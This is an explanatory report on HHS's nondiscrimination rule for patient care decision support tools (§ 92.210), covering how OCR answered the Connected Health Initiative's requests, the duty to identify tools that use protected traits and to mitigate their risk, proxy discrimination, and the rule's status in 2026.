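OCR kept the ban that CHI had asked it to withdraw and added two duties. Covered entities must look for decision tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and must try to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. OCR refused most of CHI's requests. But it left out the scheduling and supply software that CHI was worried about, and gave covered entities until May 1, 2025 to meet the new duties.

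### The text of the final provision

In the rule that HHS published on May 6, 2024, § 92.210 has three paragraphs:

- Paragraph (a) keeps the ban. A covered entity must not discriminate on any of the six grounds through its use of "patient care decision support tools".
- Paragraph (b) creates "an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify" uses of tools that "employ input variables or factors that measure" one of the six traits.
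- Paragraph (c) requires reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each tool identified under (b).

Paragraph (a) took effect on July 5, 2024. OCR allowed another 300 days for paragraphs (b) and (c) because covered entities might need time to meet new requirements.

The 2024 rule replaced "clinical algorithm", which OCR had not formally defined in 2022, with "patient care decision support tool". The new term means "any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that a covered entity uses to support clinical decisions. It includes AI, whether it works alone or assists a clinician, as well as paper flowcharts, formulas and the software in medical devices. It also includes the tools insurers use to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. HHS gave the example of a tool that Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative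 to ordinary Medicare, used to deny claims for rehabilitation without considering patients' individual circumstances.

The rule excludes tools unrelated to clinical decisions that affect patient care. OCR's examples include software for billing, medical coding, fraud detection, scheduling, inventory and staffing. Whether the rule covers a tool depends on how the covered entity uses it. It would cover a spending forecast that a hospital used to choose which patients get a nurse's visit, but not one used to plan a budget. OCR also asked for comments on whether to cover administrative tools later, and mentioned research suggesting that scheduling software can lead to rushed care for poorer patients.

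Commenters had found the 2022 warning about overreliance confusing. OCR replied that § 92.210 concerns the use of a tool, not reliance on it. It described overreliance as using a tool beyond its reasonably expected scope, in place of a clinician's judgment. A doctor who nearly always agrees with a well-tested score should therefore face little risk of violating the rule for that reason alone.

### How OCR judges "reasonable efforts"

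OCR did not prescribe any steps. It said it would judge each case on its facts, and HHS listed four factors it may consider in deciding whether a covered entity tried hard enough to identify its tools:

- the entity's size and resources, so that a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer would have to do more than a small practice;
- whether the entity used the tool as the developer intended and regulators approved, or customized it;
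- whether the developer had told the entity about a potential for discrimination, or the entity had found a protected trait among the inputs;
- whether the entity has a process for evaluating tools, such as asking developers, reading medical journals or analyzing complaints.

OCR also considers a hospital's size and resources when it assesses mitigation. If a hospital has reason to believe that a tool uses a protected trait, or should know that the tool could discriminate, OCR expects it to check public sources or ask the developer. The hospital does not have to obtain the developer's training data.

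Published lists already identify many of the tools that use race openly. OCR's 2022 proposal named types of tools in cardiology, obstetrics, urology, cancer care and other fields. The 2024 rule also cites a public database that lists 39 risk calculators with race as an input, six laboratory tests with race-based reference ranges, 15 drugs with race-based recommendations and one race-based therapy recommendation. A small clinic can quickly check its own tools against such a list, but the list is less helpful for a commercial machine-learning model whose inputs the developer keeps secret.

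On January 10, 2025, the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) gave covered entities more practical advice in a letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*. It suggested that purchasing staff ask vendors which inputs a tool uses, and that hospitals prefer vendors who answer. Hospitals that build their own tools could have developers document any protected traits the tools use. The letter also added a fifth factor to the list, the information available when the entity used the tool.

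One test in the letter checks whether a tool's output varies with its measurement of a protected trait. This would catch the old kidney formula, but not a tool that disadvantages Black patients without using race as an input. To find that kind of tool, a hospital would need to follow another of the letter's suggestions and audit how its tools perform in real use.

The letter's other suggestions for mitigation include training staff, letting them override and report suspect results, keeping a registry of risky tools and telling patients when the hospital uses one. A hospital that still uses the race-adjusted kidney formula can switch to the newer formula. If it keeps the old one, it must make reasonable efforts to ensure that Black patients do not lose referrals or places on a transplant list because of the adjustment.

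OCR expects less work when a tool uses age than when it uses race. HHS called race "highly suspect" as an input but said that age is more likely to have a sound clinical purpose. A hospital may be able to satisfy paragraph (c) by showing a medical reason for using age. This makes the duty more manageable, because many clinical tools use age and paragraph (b) would otherwise produce a long list of tools that appear to have serious problems.

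### Why a proxy can escape the duty to look

Suppose a hospital uses a model that predicts each patient's costs from last year's spending and home address, and offers extra help to patients with high predicted costs. Black patients get less help than white patients who are just as ill, as with the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

The hospital may be violating paragraph (a), which applies regardless of the inputs. HHS wrote that Section 1557 also prohibits discrimination by proxy, in which another variable stands in for a protected trait. But the hospital can leave this model off its list under (b), because neither spending nor address measures race directly. HHS said that covered entities do not have to identify every tool with indirect measures, because there are so many possible ones. Paragraph (c) applies only to tools on the list, so it would not cover this model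 either. OCR advised only that hospitals "exercise caution" with tools known to use indirect measures.

If the model also used age, (b) would cover it. Paragraph (c) would then require efforts against "the risk of discrimination" from the tool. The text does not limit that risk to age discrimination, so read literally, it would make the hospital consider race too. OCR's commentary suggests a narrower reading, since it ties the amount of mitigation to the input that brought the tool under (b). Either way, it is odd for the duty to investigate a racially biased model to depend on whether the model uses a patient's age.

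The January 2025 letter made the boundary less clear. The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) gave the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, as an example of a tool that may need mitigation. Oximeters can overestimate oxygen in patients with darker skin and so delay their care, but they do not take race as an input. OCR apparently wanted hospitals to act on well-publicized bias even when a tool has no protected input, an expectation that hospitals could not learn from the text of (b) alone.

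### What became of CHI's requests

The table compares the requests in the letter that The App Association attached to its NTIA filing with the final rule.

| CHI's request | Outcome | OCR's reason, or what it did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the provision | Refused | OCR said it was in a unique position to specify how existing law applies to these tools |
| Consult industry and other agencies before trying again | Refused | OCR said it had received significant input, and would keep working with the FDA and ONC |
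| Cover only algorithms without human review | Refused | The rule covers tools that assist clinicians, but excludes purely administrative ones |
| Exempt uses the FDA has authorized | Refused | Bias can arise when hospitals use a device in practice, after FDA review |
| Limit liability to algorithms an entity designed, or knew or had reason to know were discriminatory | Partly granted | Knowledge matters for the duties in (b) and (c), but (a) does not mention it |
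| Exempt live conversation from human review of machine translation | Refused | The final text contains no such exemption |
| Explore contracts with developers, possibly with a safe harbor | Refused | OCR said each covered entity must comply independently |
| Wait one year before enforcing | Partly granted | OCR delayed (b) and (c), but not (a) |
| Help with compliance | Granted | OCR offered technical assistance and sent the January 2025 letter |

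None of the changes can be credited to CHI in particular, because HHS did not name commenters when it discussed § 92.210 and attributed the requests for a definition and for clearer steps to "many commenters". A single commenter asked about algorithms designed to find patients susceptible to a condition or likely to benefit from a therapy, and CHI's letter makes the same point in nearly the same words. OCR answered that covered entities may use tools that identify and address health disparities as long as the use is not discriminatory. This offered some reassurance but did not explain which uses would count as discriminatory, which is what the commenter wanted to know.

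On definitions, OCR left the calendar and supply tools that CHI had cited outside the rule, but it rejected CHI's proposal to exempt a tool just because a clinician reviews its results.

HHS refused other requests outright, but the final rule comes closer to CHI's position on knowledge. In its overview of the rule, HHS described a duty to mitigate discrimination "once made aware of the potential" for it, which resembles CHI's "reason to know" wording. It also declined to hold covered entities strictly liable, that is, liable regardless of fault. But it wrote that a provider's liability does not depend on the developer's, and paragraph (a) contains no defense for an entity that tried and failed to find a bias. When OCR explained how it would investigate, it described checking whether the entity had made reasonable efforts under (b) and then under (c). An entity that can document those efforts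 is probably fairly safe from OCR, but the rule's text does not guarantee it.

Another commenter asked for a safe harbor for entities that use an algorithm within its intended purpose, and OCR gave the same answer about independent compliance. Using a tool as intended still counts in an entity's favor as one of the four factors. The letter's advice about questioning vendors is a weaker version of CHI's idea for contracts, and following it does not protect an entity from liability.

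HHS kept the requirement that a qualified human translator review machine translations when the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source is complex or technical. The exemption CHI wanted might not have helped hospitals much, because where the rule requires interpretation of speech, it separately requires them to offer a qualified interpreter.

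Covered entities had 360 days from publication, until May 1, 2025, to prepare for paragraphs (b) and (c), which was close to the year CHI had asked for. Paragraph (a) applied after only 60 days, but OCR regarded it as existing law.

CHI's main complaint about bias was that OCR had not explained how to detect and reduce it. The factors and examples partly address this, but OCR did not specify a test for bias or what result would pass. Other commenters wanted OCR to require staff training, peer-reviewed adjustments or annual reports. HHS agreed that many of these would be good practice but decided that requiring reasonable efforts struck the right balance, given the burden on covered entities. It compared paragraph (c) to NIST's risk management framework for AI, which also leaves the choice of measures open. CHI had asked NIST to keep that framework from becoming a legal baseline. In the January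 2025 letter, OCR recommended the framework but did not require it.

CHI had also complained that the proposal gave too little weight to communication and patient consent. OCR called disclosure a best practice but declined to require covered entities to tell patients which tools they use, because the tools may change often and notices cost money.

### Where § 92.210 stands in December 2026

Section 92.210 appears to remain in force. The main court ruling against the 2024 rule is *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, in which a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the rule in October 2025 to the extent that they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, and § 92.210 is not among them. HHS says OCR will continue to enforce the rest of the rule. The ruling probably still narrows § 92.210 slightly, because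 "sex" in the rule no longer includes gender identity.

The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still contained the Section 1557 rules in mid-July 2026, and a news search found no later change.

OCR does not seem to have announced any enforcement under § 92.210. The newest entries in its *OCR News Releases & Bulletins*, from June and July 2026, concern ransomware, Title VI and the Mississippi ruling. HHS (2026) announced on September 8 that OCR had found violations of Section 1557 at Duke's medical school, but that case was about admissions. The lack of announcements is weak evidence of inactivity, since OCR may settle a complaint without announcing it. Still, the American College of Radiology was already unsure of HHS's intentions before the May 2025 deadline, citing changing policy priorities, a large reorganization and the removal of several online compliance resources.

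The larger threat to § 92.210 is the federal retreat from disparate-impact liability, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. Bias that works through a proxy is usually unintended. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". On July 23, 2026, HHS ended such liability under its Title VI rules, which cover race, color and national origin. OCR will now enforce those rules only against intentional discrimination, although it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

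The change is limited to Title VI, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so OCR could easily read § 92.210(a) the same way. The race-adjusted kidney formula would still be open to challenge, because it expressly treats patients differently by race. The model that uses spending and addresses would be very hard to challenge, because the hospital has no duty to look for it under (b), and OCR would need evidence of intentional discrimination before acting under (a). Tools that disadvantage older or disabled patients are less directly affected, because the protections for age and disability come from other laws.

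Patients might not be able to sue over an algorithm that has a disparate impact by race. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI, and a court might apply the same limit to race claims under Section 1557.

### The proposal to drop developers' disclosures

Hospitals may also lose information they need to comply. Under ONC's rule on certified health software, a hospital can learn whether a decision tool relies on race or another protected trait. HHS expected this disclosure to "work in tandem" with § 92.210.

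In December 2025, HHS proposed to eliminate those transparency requirements. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) objected in February, calling transparency "the building block for accountability". Hospitals that depend on the disclosures may want to check whether HHS has made the change final. Without the disclosures, a hospital would have to ask each developer directly, and § 92.210 does not require a developer outside Section 1557 to answer. The change could also weaken the hospital's duty to look for discrimination, because OCR considers what the developer told the hospital. A hospital that received no information would have less reason to suspect a problem, so OCR would have less reason to fault it for missing one.

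### What CHI has said since

CHI's public statements from 2024 do not make clear what it thinks of the final rule. It submitted a statement for the record of the Senate Finance Committee's hearing "Artificial Intelligence and Health Care: Promise and Pitfalls", but that hearing took place in February, three months before OCR published the rule. In October, the Connected Health Initiative (2024) was still arguing against the 2022 version in its comments to ONC.

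The debate has since moved to HHS's request for ideas on speeding up the use of AI in clinical care. Sheppard Mullin's *HHS Asks the Public* (2026) reports that HHS wanted a "forward-leaning, industry-supportive" approach and received nearly 500 comments by February 23, 2026. CCD (2026), a coalition of disability organizations, told HHS that AI raises no new legal problems under Section 1557 and other civil rights laws. CHI had made a similar point, but concluded that OCR should leave algorithms out of the rule. CCD wanted HHS to collect and publish data from developers and users, and to evaluate long-term results for patients before deploying new technology quickly.
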